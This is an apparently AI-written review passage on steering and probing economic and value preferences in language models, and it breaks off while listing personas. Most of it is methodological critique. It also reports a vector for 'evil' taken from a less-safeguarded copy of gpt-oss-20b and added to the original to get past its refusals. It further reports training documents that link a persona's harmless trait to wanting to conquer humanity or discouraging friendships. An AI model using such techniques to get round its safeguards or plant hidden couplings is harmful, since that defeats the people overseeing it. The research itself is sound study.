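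Tak and colleagues tested whether the model's choices met four standard conditions for rational choice, including that its answer stays the same when the options swap places and that its preferences don't form cycles. Steering with the emotion vectors changed the parameters and also modestly lowered the share of answers that met these conditions. Stronger steering lowered the share further.

Prompting the model to act afraid had a much larger effect. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled and rejected every coin flip, so λ could not be estimated. To draw a line on their graph, Tak and colleagues set its slope to 1.05 times the largest ratio of gain to loss that the model had rejected. The most favourable coin flip offered a $14 gain against a $5 loss, so any model that rejected every flip would get a slope of about 2.9, whatever its real attitude.

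The clearest numbers come from an experiment in which Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell items such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them.

| Condition | Selling price ($) | Buying price ($) | Selling minus buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.17 | 7.89 | −2.72 |
| Sadness vector | 5.21 | 9.95 | −4.74 |
| Disgust vector | 4.12 | 10.14 | −6.02 |
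| Sadness prompt | 4.45 | 7.44 | −2.99 |
| Disgust prompt | 3.18 | 4.82 | −1.64 |

People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay for it, but the unsteered model's buying price was higher than its selling price. In people, sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices, and disgust lowers both. The sadness vector raised the model's buying price by about $2 and did not change its selling price. The disgust vector raised the buying price by slightly more, although disgust lowers it in people. Because the two vectors raised the buying price by similar amounts, part of the effect may come from steering itself rather than from the emotion. Steering along a random direction at the same strength would show how much.

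### Patience and fairness

The Federal Reserve staff paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), *What Do LLMs Want?*, covers more parameters and reports a clear failure alongside its successes. In their first task, the dictator game, a model decides what share p of a pot of money to offer another player. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish model offers nothing. They fit the utility function

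v(p) = (1 − p) − g·max(1 − 2p, 0) − e·max(2p − 1, 0)

where g is the dislike of keeping more than half and e the dislike of getting less than half. Up to an equal split, raising the offer by one percentage point costs the model one point of the pot and reduces the inequality by two points. Utility therefore rises with the offer only if g is above ½. Below that value the best offer is zero, and above it the best offer is half the pot.

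Most estimates of g, converted from the logarithms in the paper, lie between 1.5 (Microsoft's Phi 4) and 3.7 (the Allen Institute's OLMo 2). Llama 4 Maverick is the exception at 0.17. A meta-analysis of experiments with people gives 0.42. Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) always offered nothing, so its g could not be estimated.

Cook and colleagues then built a difference-in-means vector from pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". The prompts used a version of the game disguised as a scenario about a currency trader. In the plain game, steering towards the "rational" side moved offers towards zero, and steering the other way moved them towards an equal split. Offers shifted this way in Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, OLMo 2 and, at extreme strengths, Gemma 3. The shifts were slight in the currency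 version, which Cook and colleagues say is because its wording already pushes most models towards zero.

Their main text reports distributions of offers under steering but no new estimates of g. Refitting g might not have worked, because several models' offers cluster at zero and at half the pot. Suppose steering turned half of the equal offers into zero offers. The fitted g would move to about ½, where every offer from zero to half the pot is equally good. The choice model would then predict offers spread evenly over that range, so it would no longer describe the actual offers.

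For patience, Cook and colleagues did re-estimate the parameter. They used a standard model of job search, in which an unemployed worker receives a benefit B each day along with one wage offer, and either accepts that wage for good or waits. From the offers that a model accepted and rejected, they located the lowest wage it would accept, R. The discount factor d is the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. Setting the value of accepting R equal to the value of waiting gives

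d = (R − B) / (R − B + M)

where M is the average amount by which a new offer exceeds R, counting lower offers as zero. (The game also has a small chance of ending each day, so d combines patience with the chance that it continues.) Suppose the benefit is $100 and offers of $120 and $200 are equally likely. If the model's lowest acceptable wage is $150, M is $25 and d is 50/75, or 0.67. If steering raises that wage to $180, M falls to $10 and d rises to 0.89. If the model accepts wages below the benefit, no value of d between 0 and 1 explains its choices.

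They checked whether the search model fit by requiring the answers to switch from rejecting to accepting at some wage, with fewer than half of the answers on either side being mistakes. Even after this check, d often could not be calculated. In their regressions on unsteered models, Gemma 3 has 1,080 experiments with a usable threshold and 874 with an estimate of d, while Phi 4 has 1,029 and 700. Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a version with more training in mathematics, has 618 and 273. Most models had an average d between 0.2 and 0.8, which makes them far more impatient than people.

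One study steered models along vectors for risk tolerance and for patience, since either could affect the willingness to wait. With the risk vector, the researchers could set Phi 4's estimated discount factor anywhere in a wide range, up to about 0.85. Gemma 3's estimate did not change at any steering strength. Across all models, both vectors had inconsistent effects, and neither worked clearly better. The Phi 4 result is close to a complete test, although the main text doesn't report how many of the steered experiments still passed the checks.

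Wording can change the same estimate about as much as steering can. Compared with a version about selling a financial asset, the job-search wording lowered Phi 4's discount factor by 0.38 and raised Mistral Small 3.1's by 0.46. Phi 4's estimate also changed with the size of the benefit and the average wage, which should not affect a stable level of patience. Gemma 3's estimate did not clearly depend on either, though it dropped when the benefit exceeded the average wage. Steering therefore moved the less stable of the two estimates, Phi 4's. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but researchers should measure how much an estimate varies without steering before attributing a change to the steering vector.

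### Vectors built from the model's own choices

Emotion vectors and fairness vectors come from text about the property in question. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, derived theirs from the choices themselves, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They repeatedly asked the model to choose between two gambles, each with its own probabilities of winning $0, $50 or $100. The chosen gamble stayed and a random new one replaced the other, for 3,000 choices in total. If the model picks a new gamble z′ over the current one z with probability

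π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

then the sequence returns to each gamble in proportion to π. With only two gambles and π values of 3 and 1, for example, the sequence leaves the better gamble a quarter of the time and the worse one three quarters of the time, so it spends three quarters of its time at the better one. The logarithm of π is therefore a fitted utility, estimated without a separate fitting step for every gamble.

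Zhu and colleagues then recorded activations while the model rated the appeal of each gamble in one word, and used lasso regression to predict the preference map π from these activations. Lasso resembles ridge regression but sets most weights to zero. They used the weights as the steering vector. For comparison, they made one vector from the model's answers about how much it would pay for each gamble, and another from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety".

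Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices between a gamble and a sure amount, for example an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. Steering with the two vectors based on the model's valuations made it more willing or less willing to gamble, depending on the sign. The vector based on words hardly changed its choices. At least in this model, the direction for the concept of risk evidently differs from the direction for the model's attitude to risk. They picked the best layer for each vector using the same four gambles, so the reported effects are probably somewhat too large.

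The researchers did not elicit the preference map again after steering, so they showed that four choices changed but not whether the estimated preferences did. It is also unclear why the vector works. The map π is higher for gambles that the model finds better, so a direction for "better gamble" should raise both options equally when added at every token. Since the vector favoured the risky option, it probably also contains something specific to gambling. It might instead favour an answer letter, because the best layers (39 and 41) come just before the output and the printed example lists the gamble as option A. That seems less likely, since the regression used activations from prompts with no letters to choose between.

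Zhu and colleagues also had the model rate 150 activities, from bungee jumping to cheating in an exam, on a scale from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). All three vectors changed the ratings, but the best layers were 2, 8 and 28, much earlier than for choices. With negative steering, the word vector changed the ratings more than the price-based vector did, which contradicts the paper's claim that the two vectors based on valuations consistently outperform the one based on words.

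Ratings and choices can thus respond to different vectors at different layers, so a shift on a questionnaire may not be a shift in preferences. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steering along Big Five directions reliably changed forced-choice answers, but describing a character in the prompt largely cancelled the effect. If the prompt can outweigh the vector, a steered score describes the model only in the context where it was measured.

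### Prompts and fine-tuning as comparisons

Two studies change preferences without editing activations, and both re-estimate the preferences more carefully than most steering work does. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout decide whether patients have a condition, do not have it, or need a further opinion. They used the decisions to estimate how heavily each model weighs a missed case relative to a false alarm. They then specified the weights in the prompt and estimated the ratio again.

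Because the prompt states a target, researchers can see whether the ratio moved towards it, reached it, overshot it or went the wrong way. Activation steering usually has no such target, so any movement in the expected direction can count as success. All the models had trouble adopting the costs they were given.

Yamin and colleagues also separate preferences from beliefs. If a missed case costs r times as much as a false alarm, and the model cannot defer, it should diagnose the condition whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + r). With r = 4 the threshold is 20 per cent. Suppose that steering raises the model's estimate for a patient from 15 to 25 per cent, so that it now diagnoses the condition. A researcher who still assumes 15 per cent will conclude that r is above 5.7, although the model's costs have not changed. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask the model for its probabilities as well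 as its decisions. They also predict the effect of changing only the costs and compare it with the prompt's observed effect. The same check would work for a steering vector, and it might have shown whether fear changed Qwen3-4B's valuation of money or its treatment of probabilities.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated risk aversion in twelve models from choices between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All twelve were risk averse, to different degrees. They then fine-tuned an open model, training its weights further on selected examples, towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those targets. The estimate can therefore follow a deliberate change in the model, so if steering fails to move it, the measurement isn't necessarily at fault. Because fine-tuning changes the whole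 network, the result isn't evidence that risk aversion matches a direction.

They also warn that in choice models of this form, including Tak and colleagues' formula, the same rate of gambling can correspond to two very different values of ρ. Suppose the choice is between a certain $50 and a 50 per cent chance of $100, with w(p) = p, τ = 1 and b = 0. When ρ is 1, the predicted chance of gambling is 50 per cent. When ρ falls to 0.7, it drops to 5 per cent, as expected of a risk-averse model. But when ρ falls to 0.1, it rises again to 33 per cent, because both utilities become small and noise decides more of the choices. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by using a utility that is linear in the risk parameter.

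### Steering one pairwise choice at a time

Steering along the preference direction in Gemma-3-27B has the largest effect on choices. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23, with strengths up to 6 per cent of the average activation length. The model chose the steered task about 1 per cent of the time at −0.06 and about 99 per cent of the time at +0.06. Random directions of the same length had no effect, and the model refused about as often as without steering.

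Percentages of 1 and 99 correspond to z = −2.33 and z = +2.33 in the fitted utility units used earlier, with the denominator of the Thurstonian formula set to 1. Steering therefore moved the utility difference between two equally preferred tasks by about 4.7. Pairs with unequal utilities need a larger shift to reach the same percentages, so the true shift is probably larger.

Gilg and colleagues report some weaknesses in their design. They used 50 pairs to choose the layer and 150 others to measure the main effect, but two pairs appear in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contain a task from the first set. They also chose the displayed range of strengths after seeing the results, partly based on a check of whether the text remained coherent. Neither problem could plausibly produce a swing from 1 to 99 per cent, though the exact figures may slightly overstate the effect. The percentages also count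 only trials in which the model gave a usable response.

When only one of two harmless tasks was steered, pushing it down made the model choose the other almost every time, but pushing it up made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest this is because harmless tasks already score near the top of the scale. Alternatively, pushing an activation down may damage the model's reading of that task, so that it picks the intact one. The results for random directions count against this second explanation, unless the damage depends on the direction.

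Steering worked at layers 17 to 26, before the layer where the probe predicted utilities best, and this may be because the choice is made in the middle layers. When Gilg and colleagues copied activations from one run into another, the end-of-turn token influenced the choice mainly in those layers. If the choice is largely determined by layer 26, later activations may still encode each task's utility, but changing them would not affect the choice.

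This experiment shows that the direction affects choices, but it cannot show that a preference factor moved, because the researchers choose which task to push up.

The same method had almost no effect on Qwen-3.5-122B in the pilot described earlier, perhaps because of that model's design. But success depends on more than the model. Cook and colleagues could not change Gemma 3's patience at any steering strength, while Gilg and colleagues shifted the task choices of a Gemma 3 of the same size almost completely. The two studies used different vectors and different tasks.

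### Strength, coherence and failure

For a choice between two answer letters, the relation between steering strength and probability has a simple form. A language model assigns each possible next token a score, its logit. Buchanan and Foster use the fact that the odds of answering A over B depend only on the difference between the two logits:

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) / T

Here T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If each unit of steering adds a constant amount to u_A − u_B, the log-odds rise in a straight line and the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is steeper at lower temperatures, so the same amount of steering can appear to shift a preference slightly or reverse it completely, depending on a setting unrelated to preferences. Tak and colleagues ran the models without random sampling (in effect, at a temperature of zero), so each answer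 depends only on which logit is highest.

The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, because large pushes take activations away from anything the later layers normally receive. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this with a factor D(m) that shrinks as the strength m grows. For an answer that the vector pushes towards, its reasoning gives

log-odds = (ω·h + m·ω·v)·D(m) + k

where h is the original activation, v the steering vector, ω the direction that determines the answer, and k a constant. The paper applies the same idea to what it calls utility, which there means whether the output is still a coherent answer to the task, not how much the model likes something. A preference vector has almost no projection onto the direction for coherence, so the middle term disappears and coherence can only decay. The fitted curves typically had an R² above 0.97. This is good support for the shape,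 but a smooth curve with several free constants would fit many explanations equally well.

The table illustrates the consequences with invented numbers. It assumes that D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/25), that the vector adds one unit to the log-odds per unit of strength, and that the model has even odds before steering. The log-odds for coherence are 6·D(m) − 2.

| Strength m | Chance of target answer, straight line | Chance of target answer, with decay | Chance of a coherent answer |
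|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 72% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | 85% | 96% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 73% |
| 10 | 100% | 88% | 31% |
| 20 | 100% | 76% | 16% |

The effect on the answer peaks at a strength of 5 and then weakens, while coherence keeps falling. Up to a strength of 2, the two curves for the target answer are nearly the same and coherence barely drops. Comparing only strengths 0 and 20 would show a moderate effect, but not the much stronger one in between or the loss of coherence.

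Incoherent text can still end in a valid answer. Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards fear at a strength of 100, the top of the range that worked best for that model, and asked whether it preferred $105 tomorrow or $100 today. In the reasoning they print, the model wrote that it was shaking, began to ask itself which option was worse, repeated the instructions and finally answered B. Anyone collecting only the letters would record a preference for $100 today. The check on the choice model therefore has to include the reasoning, or at least questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between $30 and $20.

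Steering strengths are also hard to compare between models. For vectors of length 1, Tak and colleagues' best range was 20 to 40 for Qwen3-4B, 80 to 100 for Qwen3-8B and 8 to 10 for Olmo-3-7B. Zhu and colleagues used values up to 900. Gilg and colleagues express the strength as a fraction of the average activation length, which makes the numbers more comparable, although the same fraction may still have different effects in different models.

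Steering can fail for several reasons. It can't raise a rate that is already near 100 per cent, which may explain why steering models toward harmless tasks had little effect. It also does little if the answers hardly depend on the options. Tak and colleagues found that models answering without written reasoning often gambled at about the same rate whatever the expected value, and excluded those models from the utility estimates. A vector made from unsuitable data can also fail, as the one Zhu and colleagues made from a word list did. Cook and colleagues suspect that some preferences are spread so widely over the network that no single vector captures them. They could not test this, and a failed steering experiment can't show it, because a better vector might exist.

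### Rescoring a preference factor

No study in this group has steered a model with a factor's vector and then remeasured its preferences, but most of the materials for this test already exist for Gemma-3-27B. Researchers could compute the vector by subtracting the mean activation in contexts with low factor scores from the mean in contexts with high ones, holding out some contexts. They would then add the vector at every token and rescore the model at several strengths, treating each strength as a new column of the table. Each choice compares two tasks, so 500 tasks with 15 comparisons each would require 3,750 choices per column. Seven strengths, including zero, would require about 26,000 choices.

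Measurement noise would affect the item pattern much more than the factor score. Utilities from repeated runs on Gemma correlated at 0.94, so if they are standardised, noise accounts for about 0.06 of their variance. The change in one task's utility between two runs then has a noise variance of 0.12. If every loading is 0.5 or −0.5, raising the factor by one unit changes each of the 500 utilities by 0.5, and the squared changes add up to 125. Noise adds about 60 to that total. Even perfect steering of the factor would therefore leave about a third of the squared change outside the predicted pattern, and researchers who expected a residual near zero would wrongly conclude that the steering had failed. The factor score would have a standard error of only 0.03, because the noise mostly averages out over 500 tasks. Comparing two unsteered runs would show how much residual to expect from noise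 alone.

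## What else moves when a direction is steered

If a direction matches a preference factor, steering along it should shift the related choices together and leave unrelated choices unchanged. To check this, researchers have to measure behaviour they were not trying to change.

### Cross-effect tables

A cross-effect table has a row for each direction that researchers steer along and a column for each trait or value that they measure. The entry in row b and column b′ is the change in b′ after steering towards b, so the diagonal contains the effects on the targets. The invented table below gives these changes for three Schwartz values, in percentage points.

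| Steered towards | Benevolence | Universalism | Power | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Universalism | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Power | 1 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
| **Column mean** | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Steering towards benevolence seems to raise power (by 10 points) more than universalism (by 8). Schwartz's theory predicts the reverse, because universalism is next to benevolence on his circle of values and power is opposite. But the benevolence vector is strong and raises every column, by 9 points on average. Power is also easy to raise, gaining 10 points on average across the three vectors.

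Neither fact concerns the relation between benevolence and power. To isolate that relation, researchers subtract the row mean and the column mean from each entry. They then add back the overall mean, which the two subtractions have removed twice:

residual(b, b′) = T(b, b′) − row mean(b) − column mean(b′) + overall mean

For the effect of the benevolence vector on power, this gives 10 − 9 − 10 + 6 = −3. The full set of residuals follows the theory:

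| Steered towards | Benevolence | Universalism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Universalism | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Power | −3 | −3 | 6 |

Power rose by 10 points, but its residual is −3 because the rise predicted from the strength of the vector and the ease of raising power was 13 points.

### Steering one value and measuring the others

Abootorabi and colleagues built such tables for 20 Schwartz values, using seven steering methods on the base models Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each entry is the change in how often the model picks, from two answers, the one that expresses the measured value. Each table has 20 × 19 = 380 off-diagonal entries, one for each ordered pair of different values.

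Their main score multiplies each residual by the similarity the theory predicts for the two values, then averages the products over the 380 pairs. It is high if steering raises neighbouring values and lowers opposed ones, relative to the row and column means. Suppose the similarities in the invented table are 0.95 for benevolence and universalism, −1 for benevolence and power, and −0.95 for universalism and power. The score over the six off-diagonal entries is then 2.27. Using the raw entries instead of the residuals would give −1.04, which would seem to contradict the theory.

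Vectors taken from contrasts between activations had clearly positive scores, while vectors optimised on the model's outputs scored near zero. On Qwen, most of the methods had similar gains on the targets, so they would have seemed nearly interchangeable if only the targets had been measured.

A second score doesn't depend on the size of the effects. Abootorabi and colleagues grouped the pairs by their distance on the circle, from one step to ten, averaged the residuals at each distance, and calculated a rank correlation that is 1 if the average falls at every step. On Qwen, the four activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the three optimised ones between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99. The optimised ones scored below zero, which they interpret as steering that systematically favours opposed values. That seems too strong,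 because a rank correlation over ten distances has a standard error of about 0.33 when there is no relation. The high scores are convincing, but the low and negative ones could be noise around zero.

Single table entries are also noisy. The researchers sampled 200 question pairs per value and held out a tenth of them for testing. With only about 20 test questions, one changed answer moves an entry by 5 points. Averages over many entries are more reliable, although all entries for the same measured value use the same 20 questions.

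#### How a target score can move by a shortcut

An optimised vector only has to make the value-expressing answer more probable, and it can do so through any property that distinguishes that answer from the neutral one. In the dataset, the value-expressing answers average 22.2 tokens and were mostly written by people, while the neutral ones average 26.8 tokens and were written by a language model. A vector that made the model favour shorter or more human-sounding answers would raise the target score for all 20 values without affecting any value.

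This kind of vector would raise every entry in its row of a cross-effect table by a similar amount, so subtracting the row mean would leave almost nothing. This fits the near-zero scores of the optimised vectors, but Abootorabi and colleagues did not identify the shortcuts, so it is only one possible explanation. Activation contrasts can pick up the same property, but their effects on neighbouring values suggest that they pick up the value too.

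They also asked what predicts the pattern of side effects. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the main transfer score correlated at 0.84 with how closely the vectors' arrangement matched the Schwartz circle, and at 0.78 with the gain on the target. The gap between the two correlations widened from 0.06 to 0.18 for a third score, which uses only the rank order of the residuals across families of values.

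The arrangement therefore predicts side effects better, but only slightly. With 14 points, the 95 per cent interval around its correlation of 0.84 is roughly 0.56 to 0.95, which includes 0.78. The two predictors are hard to separate on Llama, because the three methods with the best arrangement also had by far the largest gains. Qwen is the better test because its methods had similar gains, but it supplies only seven of the points.

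Arguments with several value labels, which may account for part of the vectors' arrangement, could also explain some of the transfer. Abootorabi and colleagues did not report cross-effects for the subset with fewer such arguments. These shared arguments cannot explain all of the transfer, though, because the optimised vectors came from the same data and hardly transferred.

### Behaviours linked by training documents

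Two behaviours can also move together because a model has learned that they belong to the same character. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links deliberately in *Behavioral Couplings*, using three invented characters with two unrelated behaviours each. One loves owls and acacia trees, another studies quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and a third explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

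For each character, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 generated documents, such as encyclopedia entries and excerpts from novels, mixed with ordinary web text. The documents described the character but included no examples of an assistant behaving like it. After training, the model showed almost none of the character's behaviours when asked relevant questions.

The researchers then computed a difference-in-means vector for the first behaviour in each pair and steered along it at many layers and strengths. At the best settings, all the model's answers showed the first behaviour. The second behaviour also appeared in up to 60 per cent of answers for the owl character, 90 per cent for the quantum character and 70 per cent for the duck. The same steering never produced the second behaviour in a copy of Qwen3.5-9B that had not been trained on the documents.

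These figures are the highest over a range of settings, and the effect occurred only in parts of that range. The researchers used ten test questions per behaviour and no random sampling, so 60 per cent probably means six answers. With so few answers, chance could inflate the highest rate, but it would be just as likely to do so in the untrained copy.

The vectors for the two behaviours might simply overlap, in which case steering along one would also push the model along the other. To test this, Hahm and colleagues computed a vector u for the second behaviour and removed its component from the vector v for the first:

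v′ = v − [(v · u) / (u · u)] u

The new vector v′ is perpendicular to u. It still produced the first behaviour in every answer, and the second in up to 70, 80 and 60 per cent of answers for the three characters. The best layers and strengths were different. Overlap with u therefore doesn't explain the result.

The two behaviours may not be separate inside the model, because later layers may respond to directions other than the one the researchers estimated. Suppose the estimated direction for the second behaviour is u = (1, 0) and the steering direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the second behaviour increases by 1 for each unit on the first coordinate and by 0.5 for each unit on the second. Steering along v raises it by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Removing the component along u gives v′ = (0, 0.8), which still raises it by 0.4 because the second coordinate also affects the behaviour.

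The link depends on which behaviour researchers bring out. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the first behaviour instead of steering it, the second appeared in 49 to 93 per cent of answers. When they fine-tuned it on a similar preference that the documents did not mention, such as cats instead of owls or chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the second behaviour appeared in at most 10 per cent. A general loosening of the model's behaviour would not explain this difference.

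Links can also form indirectly. The researchers added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64 per cent of answers, although no document had described the duck style and whisky together. In a separate experiment without the whisky documents, the researchers first trained the model to stop discouraging friendships. Fine-tuning still produced the duck style, but the model no longer advised against friendship.

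Such a link would look like a factor in a table of choices. If some contexts brought out the owl character and others did not, the preferences for owls and acacias would rise and fall together, and both would have high loadings. Steering might also move them in proportion. The factor would then describe which character the model is imitating, rather than a common reason for liking owls and acacias. In contexts that never bring out the character, neither preference would vary, and the factor would not appear in the analysis.

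### Traits that move, stay put or resist

A cross-effect table is informative only if steering can change the traits in it. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested whether steering could change 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover clinical conversation, general personality and style, elementary teaching, and carrying out tasks as an agent. For each trait they computed a persona vector, steered with it at six strengths from 0 to 2.5, and had a language model score from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the trait.

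A natural, or default, trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points at full steering strength. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. A trait is intractable, or resistant, if it starts below 70 and its score barely changes, or if the model will not produce the examples needed to find its vector. The table shows how many traits fell into each group, in the order default, steerable, resistant.

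| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversation | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General personality and style | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent tasks | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The six default traits include empathy, patience and being goal-oriented. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinical traits as desirable, including all six defaults. Steering increased exaggeration, hallucination and flattery the most, so the traits it moves are mostly ones that a developer would want to suppress.

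Default traits partly reflect a ceiling effect, because a trait that already scores 90 can gain only 10 points. Steering in the negative direction could show whether a default trait's vector has any effect, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. In a cross-effect table, a default trait would seem unaffected by every vector, which a researcher could mistake for precise steering.

A model can also seem to resist steering because of the method used to extract the vector. When asked to be evil, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples, so the standard procedure had no activations from them to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a public version of the model with weaker safeguards and added it to the original. This raised the original's evil score to about 62, so it could express the trait, although its answers varied widely and some still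 ended in refusal.

The labels are rough, because changing the required gain from 10 to 5 or 15 points relabels up to 10 traits in a model, and gpt-oss-20b graded all the answers, including its own. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found similar variation among writing-style traits in a Qwen and a Llama model. Bullet points, formal tone and step-by-step explanations steered well in both, while rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style steered poorly. Qwen more often became incoherent, while the vector more often had no effect on Llama, so the same weak score can have different causes.

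#### Pairs of traits

Zeng and colleagues also steered along two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, but only in Qwen3-8B, at layer 20 and full strength. They compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone. They counted a pair as combining if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points, and as collapsing if both lost more than 20. In the remaining pairs, one trait dominated.

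| Pair | Number | Combined | One dominated | Both collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A default and a steerable trait | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only 64 pairs combined, so at this strength the effects of two vectors are usually not additive. The published definitions of the last two columns overlap, so the boundary between them is uncertain. For example, a pair would count as both dominated and collapsed if one trait fell from 95 to 60 and the other from 90 to 40.

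All 40 collapses involved two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues conclude that default traits act as anchors, but a default trait also appears without a vector, so interference from a second vector weakens it less than it weakens a steerable trait, which depends on its own vector. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length also produces a vector about 1.4 times as long as either, and steering with a longer vector tends to make the text incoherent.

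Some pairs of traits should collapse when steered together because the traits are opposites. The inventory includes both optimistic and somber, and if they have opposite loadings on a factor, steering towards both should cancel out. Counting collapses by whether the traits are steerable doesn't separate such opposites from unrelated traits that interfere with each other. A useful control would pair each vector with a random vector of the same length. If the trait's score fell as much as it did with another trait's vector, the cause would be the size of the change to the activations. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controls with random vectors.

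### A general factor or an imprecise intervention

Gilg and colleagues found that the direction that predicts and steers Gemma-3-27B's task choices also affects its open-ended generation. Steering along it changes the model's stance towards its tasks and its willingness to refuse.

This could mean that the model computes a single quantity, roughly how favourable something is in the current context, and that its choices, stance and refusals all depend on it. The direction would then match a general preference factor well. Alternatively, the probe's weights may combine a signal for valuation with a signal for readiness to comply, and steering would change both at once.

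The comparison with random directions does not settle this, because a mixture of several meaningful components would also pass it. Four other kinds of result could help separate the explanations.

The side effects of steering can be split into a part that reverses with the sign of the steering and a part that does not. The first is half the difference between the effects of positive and negative steering, and the second is half their sum. Kirin's correction for the order of two replies uses the same split.

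If refusals rise by 12 points with positive steering and by 8 with negative steering, the part of the change that reverses with the sign of steering is 2 points and the part that stays the same is 10. Most of the change is therefore a disturbance that steering causes in either direction. Steering an evaluative factor should mainly produce the part that reverses, at least for behaviours whose rates start far from 0 and 100 per cent.

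The shape of the whole cross-effect table is also informative. If every vector acted only through one general factor, the entry for steering b and measuring b′ would be the vector's strength r(b) multiplied by the loading c(b′), so all rows would be multiples of one another. Subtracting row and column means is a poor way to look for such a factor, because it leaves only

[r(b) − r̄] × [c(b′) − c̄]

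where r̄ and c̄ are the averages. If all the loadings were equal, nothing would remain. The residuals that Abootorabi and colleagues analyse could therefore look the same whether or not a general factor raised every value. Their raw tables would be more useful here.

The residuals do show that one factor is not enough for values. A circle needs two, because the expected similarity of values at angles θ and θ′ is

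cos(θ − θ′) = cos θ · cos θ′ + sin θ · sin θ′

which is a sum of two products of a strength and a loading. If the side effects follow the circle even approximately, they require at least two factors, with or without a general one beneath them.

Comparing vectors found in different ways would also help show whether a general factor causes the side effects. For the preference direction, the second vector could be the difference in mean activation between tasks that Gemma likes and tasks that it dislikes. If a general factor is the cause, the two vectors should change stance and refusals in similar proportions. If they moved choices equally but differed in their other effects, the side effects would come from the particular vectors. The value vectors in Qwen3.5-9B followed the second pattern, with similar gains on their target values but different effects on neighbouring ones.

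Researchers could remove the steering vector's component along a separate refusal direction and steer again. If the choices still changed but the refusals did not, the original vector was a mixture of preference and refusal. If both still changed, the result would be hard to interpret, because Hahm and colleagues found that a linked behaviour can persist after its direction is removed.

Their work also suggests a possible reason steering has broad effects, which none of these tests fully rules out. Gemma's training may have linked liking a task, speaking confidently about it and agreeing to do it, just as the invented documents linked owls and acacias. If so, the three would move together. Testing models with different training data would help, but only if steering changes their choices, and it barely changed Qwen-3.5-122B's.

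## Whether one direction serves across personas, prompts and training

Most of the probing and steering results so far come from models answering in their default assistant persona. A preference core has to persist when the context changes, and one of the hardest tests researchers have tried is giving the model a different character.

There are three main views of what a model's personas have in common. The first is that a single agent underlies all the personas and its preferences show in each of them. Critics and supporters both call this the "Shoggoth" picture, after a fictional monster that AI researchers often draw in a smiling mask. The second is that each persona has its own preferences, which the network computes separately. The third is that the personas share the machinery that evaluates options, but the evaluations change with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) propose a version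 of this third view as a hypothesis in *Where is the Mind?*

The views predict different results when a probe trained on one persona's choices is applied to another's activations. If the preferences are separate, the probe should fail. If the personas share a mechanism, the probe should predict the new persona's preferences, even where they are the opposite of the first persona's. If there is one underlying agent, probes trained on any persona should detect traces of the same preferences.

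### Sixteen personas in one model

Gilg and colleagues' table of utilities for Gemma-3-27B covered the model under fifteen paragraph-long character descriptions and with no description, a condition they call the Assistant. Gemma has no separate slot for system instructions, so they put each description before the task in the user's message.

The first two principal components account for 52 per cent of the variance in the sixteen sets of utilities. They would account for less than 20 per cent if the sets were unrelated, so the personas differ along a few shared dimensions. But nearly half the variance lies outside those two components, and no single factor summarises how a persona changes Gemma's preferences.

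A set of similar personas would make transfer look better than it is. Gilg and colleagues therefore grouped the personas by their utilities and kept one from each group:

- Aura, which claims to have subjective experience and dislikes mechanical tasks
- a mathematician, who wants problems with a definite answer
- a strategist, who wants influence and despises helping people
- a contrarian, who picks whatever most people would not
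- a slacker, who picks whatever takes least effort
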